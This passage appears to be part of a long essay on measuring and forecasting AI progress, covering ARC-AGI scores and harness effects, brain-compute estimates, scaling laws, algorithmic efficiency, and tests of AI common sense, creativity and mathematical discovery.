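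The computer scientist Boaz Barak, commenting on Chollet's essay on his blog, *Windows on Theory*, agrees with parts of both positions. He doubts that intelligence is the right thing to worry about. He wrote that software would surely soon reach an IQ of 300 "or whatever the maximum possible value is", but that people who changed history rarely did so by intelligence alone. He does think that science has accelerated, because people use each advance to make the next. Quantum physics led to better computers, and physicists now use computer simulations. He also expects that a large simulated population of average people, running at high speed, would make discoveries faster. On this view, progress can speed up without any machine that is cleverer than a person, though this is a weaker claim than that progress will explode.

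### Intelligence as efficient learning

In 2019 Chollet proposed measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its initial knowledge and its experience. If two people become equally good at a card game, one after ten hands and the other after a thousand, the first seems more intelligent, unless she already knew a very similar game. Skill alone is a poor guide, because a programmer can build it in, as with Deep Blue, or a company can produce it by training on huge amounts of data. Legg and Hutter's formula also favours fast learners, since slow ones miss out on reward, but it doesn't lower an agent's score for what it knew at the start.

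ARC Prize, the foundation Chollet co-founded to run his tests, applies the same idea to AGI in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill that a person can, as efficiently as a person can. This definition avoids the no-free-lunch theorem because it covers only skills that people can learn, not every possible problem.

ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 are designed to hold prior knowledge constant. The test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The puzzles require only basic ideas that nearly everyone has, such as counting and the notion of an object, and the sets used for official scores are not public. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people scored 97% and 98% on ARC-AGI-1's private puzzles. Between two and ten members of the public tried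 each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, and at least two of them solved it. This doesn't mean that a typical person could solve every puzzle.

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026, consists of simple games without instructions, so players have to discover both the rules and the aim. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains the scoring. Ten people play each game for the first time, and the second best of them sets the standard. An AI system's score on a level is the ratio of that person's number of actions to the system's, squared. If the person took 10 actions, a system that took 20 scores 25% and one that took 100 scores 1%. A system that takes fewer actions than the person gets no extra credit.

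This measures one kind of efficiency more directly than the grid puzzles do, but it doesn't count thinking between actions or anything the system learned in training. A model that had practised on thousands of similar games could therefore score highly without being an efficient learner in Chollet's sense.

### From below 1% to 100%

No leading model scored as much as 1% on ARC-AGI-3 when it launched. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes an analysis of 160 games that shows how they failed. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 often mistook an unfamiliar game for Tetris, Breakout or another classic. In one game, Opus 4.7 learned that one action turned a container and another poured paint, but didn't realise that it had to line up the container before using it.

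Six months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra nearly completed the test. ARC Prize observed that it turned each game into a short set of logical rules and invented a shorthand to track them. The model took fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels.

The scores depend heavily on the software that connects the model to the game. ARC Prize's standard set-up lets a model keep only the notes it writes. A second set-up, the provider adapter, also preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses it when it gets too long. The table combines the scores on ARC Prize's *Results* page with the standard scores that ARC Prize and Faisal (2026) report in *ARC Prize 2026*.

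| Model | Date (2026) | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, standard | ARC-AGI-3, adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 July | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2 September | 98.5% | 95.0% | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13 October | 98.5% | 91.3% | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November | 98.5% | 93.8% | 81.2% | 97.7% |
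| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November | 98.5% | 95.8% | 70.3% | 100% |

The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objects to the popular comparison of GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% because the two models used different set-ups. With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning setting off, far above its best standard score. On the standard set-up, the score rose from Sol's 7.8% to Astra's 62.7%, which is still remarkable for eight weeks.

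In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet rules out software that contains knowledge of the benchmark but accepts general settings that any customer can use, provided that testers report the settings and the cost. This distinction seems reasonable. A person remembers her own reasoning from one move to the next, so a model that can do the same has no unfair advantage. Test-specific help, however, may not carry over to other games. With software written for one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on that game and zero on an unfamiliar one.

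Training for the test is harder to rule out. Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 improved on the earlier Opus 4.8 by much less on Witness, a private set of puzzle games, than on ARC-AGI-3. In a game that combined rules in an unusual way, Opus 5 did worse than Opus 4.8. Guanghan Ning, who created Witness, says the pattern fits training on similar games, though his test can't show what data Anthropic used.

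ARC Prize also tracks cost, because it regards solving problems cheaply as part of intelligence. On ARC-AGI-2, the best entry in its 2025 contest scored 24% at $0.20 a puzzle. In 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 62% at $1.68 a puzzle on a low-effort setting, according to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*. For ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize gives the cost of the whole test. GPT-5.5's score of 0.43% cost about $10,000. GPT-6 Astra's 62.7% cost $26,098, while its 99.9% cost only $18,817, because a model that needs fewer actions also needs less computing. ARC Prize estimates that a human player's brain uses less than a tenth of a cent's worth of electricity per game. By that measure, which excludes wages, people are still far more efficient.

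Specialised systems can also do well. Yi-Chia Chen won the 2026 contest on ARC-AGI-2 with a system built for the puzzles, which scored 91.25%, up from the previous year's 24%. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) describes a program that scored 13% on the public puzzles, uses no neural network and costs $0.000035 a puzzle. The ARC tests can be given to any system, but how strongly a score indicates general intelligence depends on what else the system can do. A score of 91% from a purpose-built system is much weaker evidence than the same score from a model that also writes software and proves theorems.

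In 2024, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet said that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years by drawing the field into language models (Afifi-Sabet, 2026). Yet ARC Prize's post on GPT-6 Astra, which Chollet reviewed before publication, calls the model a step change and meaningful progress towards generalisation, though it doesn't call it AGI. The test games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world, and the foundation had said from the start that a perfect score would not be proof of AGI.

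According to the same post, ARC Prize is working out how to test AI systems for recursive self-improvement and open-ended innovation. In 2017 Chollet had argued that civilisation as a whole was already improving itself recursively, but slowly, and that better brains would not change the pace. By planning a test, he is treating the matter as something to measure rather than something theory has ruled out, though he need not expect an intelligence explosion. The next version, ARC-AGI-4, is due in early 2027 and will set tasks that require new ideas.

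## Can computing power stand in for intelligence?

Tests such as ARC-AGI can score only machines that already exist. Decades before any machine came close to human ability, forecasters wanted a measure they could project into the future, and many chose computing power. They extended the trend in computer prices to estimate when a machine with as much computing power as a brain would become affordable.

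### How many operations is a brain worth?

In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, the robotics researcher Hans Moravec (1998) estimated the brain's computing power from that of the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. The retina checks about a million patches of the image for edges and movement ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each check, so matching the retina would take 1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 10⁹ instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec estimated that matching the whole brain would take 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

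Scaling up by size is the weakest step because it assumes that the rest of the brain does about as much computing for its size as the retina. The result also depends on how size is measured. In the 1980s Moravec scaled up by the number of neurons and got 10¹³. Moravec (2004) recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that he later switched to volume, since neurons in the brain tend to be larger than those in the retina, and that the estimate rose tenfold.

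In his 2001 essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing power from its connections. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second per connection, and got 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second.

Joseph Carlsmith's *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020) gives the most careful estimate. He consulted more than 30 experts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the junctions where one neuron signals to another. Carlsmith thinks a typical neuron fires only 0.1 to 1 times a second, far below Kurzweil's 200, so 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals cross synapses each second. Allowing 1 to 100 operations for each signal gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second. He thinks 10¹⁵ is more likely than not enough to match the brain, and sees a less than 10% chance that a machine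 would need more than 10²¹.

Carlsmith estimates how much computing power would be enough to match the brain, which may be more than the minimum needed. He compares his method to counting the bricks in an old bridge, which shows how many bricks are enough but not whether a better engineer could use fewer. Published estimates range from 10¹² to 10²⁸ operations per second (AI Impacts, 2015), partly because some researchers wanted to copy the biology in much finer detail than others.

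### Comparing a chip with a brain

Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second at the low numerical precision common in AI. Newer chips are faster. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs, the AI chips it develops with Google, in the third quarter of 2026, with the combined computing power of 2 million H100s. The average TPU therefore performs about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. That is 25 times Moravec's estimate for the brain and 2.5 times Carlsmith's central figure, but an eighth of Kurzweil's.

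By Carlsmith's figure, Broadcom shipped the computing power of 2 million brains in three months. That hardware didn't amount to 2 million artificial people, partly because of memory. Moravec guessed that each synapse stores about a byte, so a brain with 100 trillion synapses would hold about 100 terabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so it would take 1,250 of them to match that.

Computing power is a poor stand-in for intelligence mainly because a fast chip needs software, which somebody has to write or train. Training takes far more computation than running the finished program. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) gives the example of an image-recognition network that uses about 10¹⁰ operations to classify a picture but took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as many. The brain estimates cover the computation needed to run a mind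 that someone already has, not what it would take to make one.

### From hardware to a date

Kurzweil's 2005 forecast shows how much can depend on the missing software. In AI Impacts' reconstruction, $1,000 will buy 10¹⁷ calculations per second in the early 2030s, and the world will spend a trillion dollars a year on computing. That is a billion times $1,000, so each year's new machines will perform 10²⁶ calculations per second, about Kurzweil's estimate for all living human brains combined. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 alone will buy 10²⁶ calculations per second. Each year's new machines will then have a billion times the capacity of humanity, and Kurzweil calls that the singularity.

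AI Impacts doesn't see why the threshold should be a billion, or why machines equal to all of humanity wouldn't already be disruptive in the early 2030s. The forecast also requires rapid hardware progress. Going from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁶ in about 13 years takes 30 doublings, or one every five months. In 2005 Kurzweil put the doubling time at about a year, but he expected it to keep shrinking.

This arithmetic leaves out software, which Kurzweil addressed in a separate argument. The resolution of brain scanners was doubling every year, so he expected scientists to understand every region of the brain within two decades and to have effective software models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s. AI Impacts objects that he never compared the pace of this work with the pace of hardware progress, so the software might not be ready in time.

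If Kurzweil's estimate of the brain's computing power is a thousand times too low, computers need ten more doublings, which at one a year delays the forecast by only ten years. He made this point himself, and it is a good one. But if the necessary software depends on a discovery that nobody has made, the hardware trend can't show how long the delay will be.

Ajeya Cotra, Carlsmith's colleague at Open Philanthropy, tried to deal with this in 2020 by estimating the computation needed to train an AI system instead of the computation needed to run it. Training turns computation and data into software that nobody knows how to write by hand, so a forecast of the computation needed for training accounts for at least some of the difficulty of creating the software. She wanted to forecast when "transformative" AI would arrive, meaning AI with an effect on the world comparable to the Industrial Revolution.

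Ajeya Cotra's method is called biological anchors because it takes its reference points from biology. A person takes about 30 years, or a billion seconds, to learn to be an adult. If the brain performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, that comes to 10²⁴ operations, the lowest anchor. The highest, about 10⁴¹, is a rough count of all the computation in the nervous systems of our evolutionary ancestors. She gave most weight to anchors between the two, for which she used trends in machine learning to estimate how much computation it would take to train a neural network of roughly brain-like size. She then assumed that chips would get cheaper, budgets would grow, and better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two or three years. Her median date for transformative AI was about 2050, and in 2022 she moved it to about 2040.

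The highest anchor is 10^17 times the lowest. If the amount of computation companies can afford for training grew tenfold every three years, it would take 51 years to get from the lowest to the highest, so the forecast date depends heavily on how much weight each anchor gets. The method also assumes that enough training of roughly today's kind would produce the necessary abilities, which no measurement of the brain can test.

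### The complexity brake

Chalmers said in 2010 that the history of AI suggested the main bottleneck was software rather than hardware, because nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves made a fuller case the following year. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* lays out their argument that engineers could get the software only by understanding the brain scientifically, copying one, or building something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought all three unlikely by 2045. They argued that even copying a brain would require knowing how its parts behave, and that AI research showed no sign of speeding up.

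They also argued that progress should slow down because of what they called the complexity brake. The further scientists get into a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become. The brain is an extreme case, since evolution and experience have shaped each circuit separately. In *The Complexity Brake*, the economist Arnold Kling thought the same was true of cancer and macroeconomics. One of his readers objected that the world had looked hopelessly complex before Newton simplified it.

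Allen objected that trends like Kurzweil's work until they don't. In the extracts in *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011), Kurzweil replied that physicists predict the behaviour of a gas very well, even though nobody can predict the path of one molecule. He added that when engineers could no longer shrink vacuum tubes, they moved on to another technology. This is a fair defence of trends in hardware, but it doesn't show that the understanding of minds follows a similar trend, because the measures he cites are of price and capacity.

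He also argued that the brain must be simpler than it looks. He estimates that the genome contains only tens of millions of bytes of information about the brain's design, far too little to specify 100 trillion connections one by one. Much of the brain must therefore repeat the same patterns. That seems right, but a short design can still be very hard to find, just as a safe's combination is hard to guess even if you know it is only a few digits long.

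Companies later advanced AI by building language models without the scientific theory of human thought that Allen and Greaves had considered necessary, and without reverse-engineering the brain, which Kurzweil had called the most compelling route. Moravec came closer to predicting this in 1998, when he expected large computers "at the factory" to learn from huge sets of examples under human supervision, and their owners to copy the results into many smaller machines. If computation can produce software in this way, hardware and software are not separate bottlenecks, and computing power is a better guide to progress than Chalmers and Allen thought. But people still had to invent networks that could make good use of that power.

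### What more computation predictably improves

Language models learn by predicting the next word of a text. Their error, called loss, depends on the probability they gave the word that came next. A probability of one half counts as 1 bit of loss and a probability of one eighth as 3 bits. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that loss falls smoothly as training computation grows, roughly in proportion to computation raised to the power −0.05. Ten times the computation multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89. A loss of 3 bits becomes about 2.7, so the model gives the right word a probability of 16% instead of 12.5%. Such regularities are called scaling laws.

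A forecaster can estimate quite precisely how well a larger model will predict text, but not which questions it will answer correctly. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 10% to the right answer to a multiple-choice question and 15% to a wrong one. More training might raise these to 20% and 30%, so the model would be better at predicting the right answer but would still get the question wrong.

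Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, pooled earlier results and found that, as loss falls, task performance closely follows a simple trend in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could also alter the trend completely. By contrast, *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports that benchmark accuracy follows a simple law when researchers relate it directly to training computation.

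The results can be reconciled because prediction works best when the training method stays fixed, and companies vary theirs. After the main training, they train models further to follow instructions or suit users' preferences. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that this can change performance greatly even when the computation spent on the main training stays the same. The paper therefore estimates the upper range of scores that models with a given amount of main training reach, instead of one expected score. A law fitted to a benchmark also can't predict abilities that no benchmark measures.

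Computation is a much better guide to broad capability. Epoch AI finds that general capability correlates strongly with both training computation and release date, but the two are hard to separate because later models usually get more computation. In *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, Denain (2025) found that recent models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Phi-4 outperformed older ones with the same training computation. His trends leave out many of the best models, including OpenAI's o1, because Epoch AI had no estimates of their training computation.

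### How much do better algorithms add?

Forecasters who use effective compute have to quantify that improvement. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates of how fast the computation needed for a given level of performance has been falling. Epoch AI estimates that it halves every eight months, one research group found that it falls threefold each year, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed fourfold. All three rates are much faster than Cotra's assumption that it halves every two or three years.

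These figures agree more closely than the evidence justifies. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* puts the annual fall at several-fold and possibly tenfold or more, but warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change certain estimates by nearly a factor of ten. It also says that most of the gain may come from better data, not better algorithms. The rate chosen greatly affects forecasts, because over five years a tenfold annual gain compounds to about 400 times as much as a threefold one.

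MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a still higher estimate, about 60-fold a year, for how quickly developers learn to match an existing model's ability with less computation. Models built with inefficient methods are easy to improve on, and a commenter on the paper's LessWrong copy objected that the result depends mainly on two such models, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3, whose makers had used enormous amounts of computation to make up for the inefficiency.

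A deeper problem with multiplying computing power by algorithmic efficiency is that efficiency may depend on computing power. A technique might save half the computation in a small training run and 98% in a very large one. Its measured benefit would then rise from twofold to fiftyfold as budgets grew, even if nobody discovered anything new. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that this effect accounts for most of the recorded progress between 2017 and 2023. Two changes contributed 88% of the estimated gains (measured on a logarithmic scale), and both help more in larger training runs. One was the switch from an older kind of network to the transformer, the design behind current language models. The other was a better balance between model size and the amount of training text.

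That figure relies on extrapolation from experiments. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates algorithmic progress from models' actual scores, but it had too little data to check whether the gains depend on scale. If they do, a forecaster who multiplies the two trends will overestimate algorithmic progress when the supply of chips stops growing. Models of an explosion driven by software alone are especially prone to this error.

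### How the dated forecasts have done

Forecasters have now been attaching dates to these trends for long enough that some of the dates have passed.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Good (1965) | An ultraintelligent machine by 2000, more probably than not | Missed |
| Moravec (mid-1980s) | 10¹³ operations per second for $10,000 by 2020 or 2030 | Met by 2020 |
| Vinge (1993) | Greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030 | Still open |
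| Yudkowsky (1996) | Singularity by 2021 | Missed |
| Kurzweil (2001) | 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second for $1,000 around 2023 | Missed |
| Kurzweil (2005) | A computer passes the Turing test by the end of 2029 | Still open |
| Cotra (2020, 2022) | Transformative AI, with a median of about 2050, later about 2040 | Still open |

Moravec's successful forecast was about hardware. According to Carlsmith, by 2020 a chip costing about $10,000 could perform up to 10¹⁴ operations per second, ten times Moravec's figure, though a complete computer would have cost more. Kurzweil was too optimistic about prices. Reaching his figure in 2023 would have taken about twenty H100s, each costing well over $20,000.

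Forecasts about minds did worse, at least among those whose dates have passed. Yudkowsky predicted the singularity by extrapolating from hardware, and the hardware arrived without it. Good's forecast is weaker evidence against the method, because he gave only better-than-even odds and didn't derive the date from a trend in computing. Moravec repeatedly postponed his forecast. In 1974 he thought that an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could assemble enough computing power for a human-level machine in about ten years. By the end of that decade his estimate was twenty years, and by the mid-1980s he had moved the date to 2020 or 2030. The early dates were never really tested, because no such programme ever started, but his estimate of the computing power needed to match the brain had also risen a hundredfold by the 1990s.

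Kurzweil's 2029 forecast looks much better than it did when Allen attacked his timetable. In the Turing test, a judge converses by text with a person and a machine and must decide which is which. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran a five-minute version in 2025, and judges mistook GPT-4.5, instructed to play a human character, for the person 73% of the time. Kurzweil's formal bet on the test requires two-hour interviews, which are much harder to pass. His account of how machines would reach that level has held up less well, since scientists had no working model of the whole human brain by the mid-2020s.

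The strongest point in favour of computing power is the timing of AI's recent progress. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) observed that AI tended to improve as fast as researchers got better hardware, and predicted that in the 2020s cheap machines would have the power to match the human brain. AI systems became good at a wide range of intellectual work in that decade. However, Moravec didn't expect human-level machines to follow at once, and in *Rise of the Robots* he gave 2050 as the date when robots would begin to rival human intelligence.

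Good timing in one decade isn't enough to establish a rule, but it suggests that computing power helps predict when a kind of AI becomes affordable. It is much less useful for predicting what that AI will be able to do. The same 10²⁴ operations could train a program that only plays Go or a model that writes software.

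## Do AI systems lack common sense, creativity and intuition?

AI systems now do well on many tests of common sense, creativity and intuition, the abilities that critics say they lack. But some of these tests measure much less than their names suggest. The best evidence about machine creativity comes from mathematics.

### The trophy and the suitcase

In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test that seemed to need common sense. One of its sentences is "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large." Readers know at once that "it" means the trophy. Changing "large" to "small" makes "it" mean the suitcase. Levesque called such a pair a Winograd schema, after Terry Winograd, who had used a similar example in 1972. A program sees only one sentence from each pair, picked at random, so a trick such as choosing the nearest noun works half the time, while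 people get about 95% right.

*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) describes how quickly AI systems improved on the test. At the only contest, in 2016, the best of six systems scored 58% on a preliminary set of pronoun problems. By the end of 2019, a language model had scored 90% on the main set.

This didn't show that machines had common sense. About 14% of the sentences could be solved through ordinary word associations. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and the owner has to get "it" repaired. A machine can pick the roof simply because people talk about repairing roofs far more often than trees. Scores dropped significantly when other researchers changed the task, the training and the scoring to remove such shortcuts. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had warned Davis in 2011 that the challenge would inspire clever tricks without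 bringing anyone closer to solving the problem of understanding. Later researchers paid members of the public to write much larger sets, such as WinoGrande, but many of the new problems broke Levesque's rules.

The test's designers believed that a program would need common sense to pass, and they were wrong. Any test designer can make the same mistake, so a high score on one type of question is weak evidence. Testers learn more by trying many types and looking for easy questions that machines still get wrong.

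### Humanity's First Exam

Google researchers have built an exam out of such questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) started from widely shared social-media posts that showed leading models failing at something elementary. The researchers sorted the failures into types and wrote new questions of each type. A starting question qualified only if at least one of five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, failed it at least once in four tries. It also had to be easy to explain and answerable without expertise, and a leading model's failure on it had to look absurd.

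The finished exam has 544 questions, in 136 families of four close variants. One question shows a photograph of coffee mugs and asks how many at the front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models on families of closely related questions. The best five answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, and with repeated tries they succeeded in every family. They did worse when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and related variants, passing an average of 85.8% of the families (range 80.5% to 92.4%). Weaker models were far more erratic. One succeeded at least some of the time in about 99% of the families, but consistently in only 19%.

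Part of this gap arises because the chance of a mistake grows with the number of steps. If a model is right 97% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it will get four answers in a row right 89% of the time, but sixteen in a row only 61% of the time. The same would be true of a person with that accuracy. This matters in long jobs, where one unnoticed mistake can spoil the result.

Visual perception accounted for 73% of the remaining mistakes, and extra time to reason helped far less with pictures than with text. Only 16 of the 544 questions fall under common sense and physical reasoning, a category that includes gravity and whether an object still exists when out of sight. The exam is therefore much better evidence that models are unreliable at visual perception than that they lack common sense. *HumanSightBench* (2026) also finds consistent weaknesses on 2,876 visual questions that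 ordinary people can answer easily.

The researchers looked for questions that models get wrong, so the scores don't show how often models fail at everyday tasks. Most people would do badly on a similar exam full of optical illusions and puzzles like the one about Jack, Anne and George. The exam does show that a model can write software or prove theorems and still miscount mugs. Few people have that combination of strengths and weaknesses, which fits Chilson and Schwitzgebel's description of AI as "strange" intelligence.

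### Ten unrelated words

Creativity is harder to test, because the questions have no right answers. One quick measure, the Divergent Association Task, asks for ten words that are as different in meaning as possible. A program scores the list by the average distance between the words, which it calculates from the contexts they usually appear in. "Cat" is close to "dog" and far from "parliament". People who do well on it also tend to do well on other creativity tests.

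Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues (2026), in *Divergent creativity in humans and large language models*, compared 100,000 people with models released between January 2023 and June 2025 on divergent creativity. Several models scored higher than the average person. But the more creative half of the participants had a higher average than any model, and the top tenth were further ahead. Newer models didn't always do better. GPT-4-turbo, for example, scored well below the earlier GPT-4.

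The models also repeated the same words across lists. GPT-4-turbo put "ocean" in more than 90% of its lists, and GPT-4 put "microscope" in 70%. People's most common word, "car", appeared in 1.4% of their lists. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues reduced the repetition by raising GPT-4's temperature, which makes the model choose unlikely words more often. Its average score was then higher than 72% of the human scores.

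A single setting can raise the score so much that it is unclear what the task measures. Ten words picked at random from a dictionary would mostly be unrelated. *Beyond Divergent Creativity* (2026) compares models with a program that picks words this way, and with another that exploits the scoring method. It argues that the task mainly captures novelty, whereas a creative idea also has to be useful or apt.

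Other tests give similar results. On tests of word association, *Deep Associations, High Creativity* (2025) found no significant difference between leading models and people in general, but the highest-scoring people outscored the best models. Huang, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models as Tools, Models, and Partners*, reviewed research up to June 2026 and found that models beat the average person in most comparisons. The size of their lead depends partly on how many answers they may give. A model can list dozens of uses for a brick, and the best of fifty ideas will usually be more original than the best of five. When researchers limited the model in advance to as many answers as people gave, its lead was moderate.

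The review also describes a test of scientific ideas that covered more than 40 models and 22 fields. General intelligence scores were a poor predictor of how well a model did, though other AI models judged the ideas and may not be good judges. If the result holds, forecasters can't assume that scientific creativity rises in step with a general index. *Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity* gives another reason for caution, since it reports that divergent creativity improves less and less as models get larger.

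How much a model's outputs repeat may matter more to a forecast than their average score. *Human vs. LLM Creativity* points out that a model's stories can seem creative individually but be very similar to one another. A thousand copies of one model may try nearly the same approach to a problem unless someone deliberately makes them differ, whereas a thousand scientists working separately will try many.

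### Research ideas before and after the experiment

An idea can also sound original but turn out to be useless. In an earlier study, expert reviewers judged a language model's research ideas more novel than those of human experts. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested whether the ideas worked. They randomly assigned each of 43 researchers an idea about language-processing software, either from an expert or from a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on the experiments, then wrote a short paper. Reviewers who didn't know where the ideas came from scored the results from 1 to 10.

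| Average score | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas lost their lead on every measure. They ended up slightly behind, though with only 43 projects the final difference could be due to chance. Their steeper fall was unlikely to be due to chance.

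The model is now more than two years old, so the study is weak evidence of how good AI ideas are today. Its finding about the reviewers is less dated. Their scores for an idea before the experiment were only weakly related to the scores afterwards, and the AI ideas that had sounded most exciting tended to turn out less exciting than the others. Any test in which experts rate ideas only by reading them has this problem.

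### The mathematics of 2026

Mathematics is a good test of the claim that computers can't produce anything new, because a proof is either correct or not, however exciting it sounds. In *When machines do math*, published in The Indian Express, a mathematician recalls assuming, when ChatGPT was new, that language models could retrieve information but could not do original mathematical thinking.

In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős had made in 1946. The conjecture concerns how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart when *n* points are placed on a plane. In a square grid with one-unit spacing, nearly every point has four neighbours at that distance, which makes about 2*n* pairs. If we shrink the grid until five spacings make one unit, nearly every point has 12 partners, four along the grid lines and eight in slanting directions, because 3² +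 4² = 5². That makes about 6*n* pairs. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better than refined versions of this grid, so the number of pairs would grow only slightly faster than *n*.

The model found an infinite family of arrangements with many more pairs. According to OpenAI's announcement, quoted in Alberto's *The Month AI Conquered Math*, this was the first time AI had autonomously solved a prominent open problem central to a field of mathematics. Nine outside mathematicians checked the result and wrote it up. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports that a week later, other mathematicians had adapted the main technique to disprove another major conjecture. The proof therefore contained an idea that people could use on other problems.

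In July, the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, disproved the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939. The conjecture concerns functions that turn a list of numbers into another list by addition and multiplication. The Jacobian is a quantity that shows whether such a function is reversible close to a given point. The conjecture was that if the Jacobian is the same non-zero number everywhere, the whole function is reversible, so different inputs always give different outputs. The counterexample is a function of three numbers whose Jacobian is always −2, but which sends the inputs (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same output, (−1/4, 0, 0).

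Anyone can check this by hand. For example, the third part of the function is 2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*. For the second input it gives 2 + 4.5 − 6.5 = 0, as it should.

Finding the function was much harder. Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, explains why it looks like a "massive miracle". For the Jacobian to be constant, up to 1,329 coefficients must cancel out, but a general polynomial of this size has only 120 coefficients to adjust. Tao, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, concludes that a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find the function.

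On 6 October OpenAI released solutions to hundreds more problems, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. A unique game is a puzzle with many variables, in which each rule links two variables so that the value of one fixes the value of the other. You can satisfy nearly all the rules at once in some puzzles, and hardly any in others. The conjecture is that telling these two kinds of puzzle apart is NP-hard, which most computer scientists take to mean that no efficient program can do it. It implies that for many practical problems, even slightly improving on the standard approximate methods is equally hard. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof uses a completely new construction, according to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026).

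The model seems to have had little help. According to thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI*, it mostly worked from a single prompt that told it to produce a full solution even if the problem was open. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* reports that OpenAI gave its AI agents about 4,000 problems and they solved at least 372, or roughly 9%. No mathematician could solve that many in a lifetime. OpenAI hasn't said which problems the agents failed to solve, so outsiders can't tell what kinds are still too hard.

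Two of these results are counterexamples, but a wider sample doesn't suggest that AI is better at finding odd cases than at building theories. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), posted on the forum LessWrong, an analyst who writes as djbinder examined the 300 most-discussed open problems. Counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the results people had obtained over the past decade. Of the top 100 problems, 32 had been resolved in six months.

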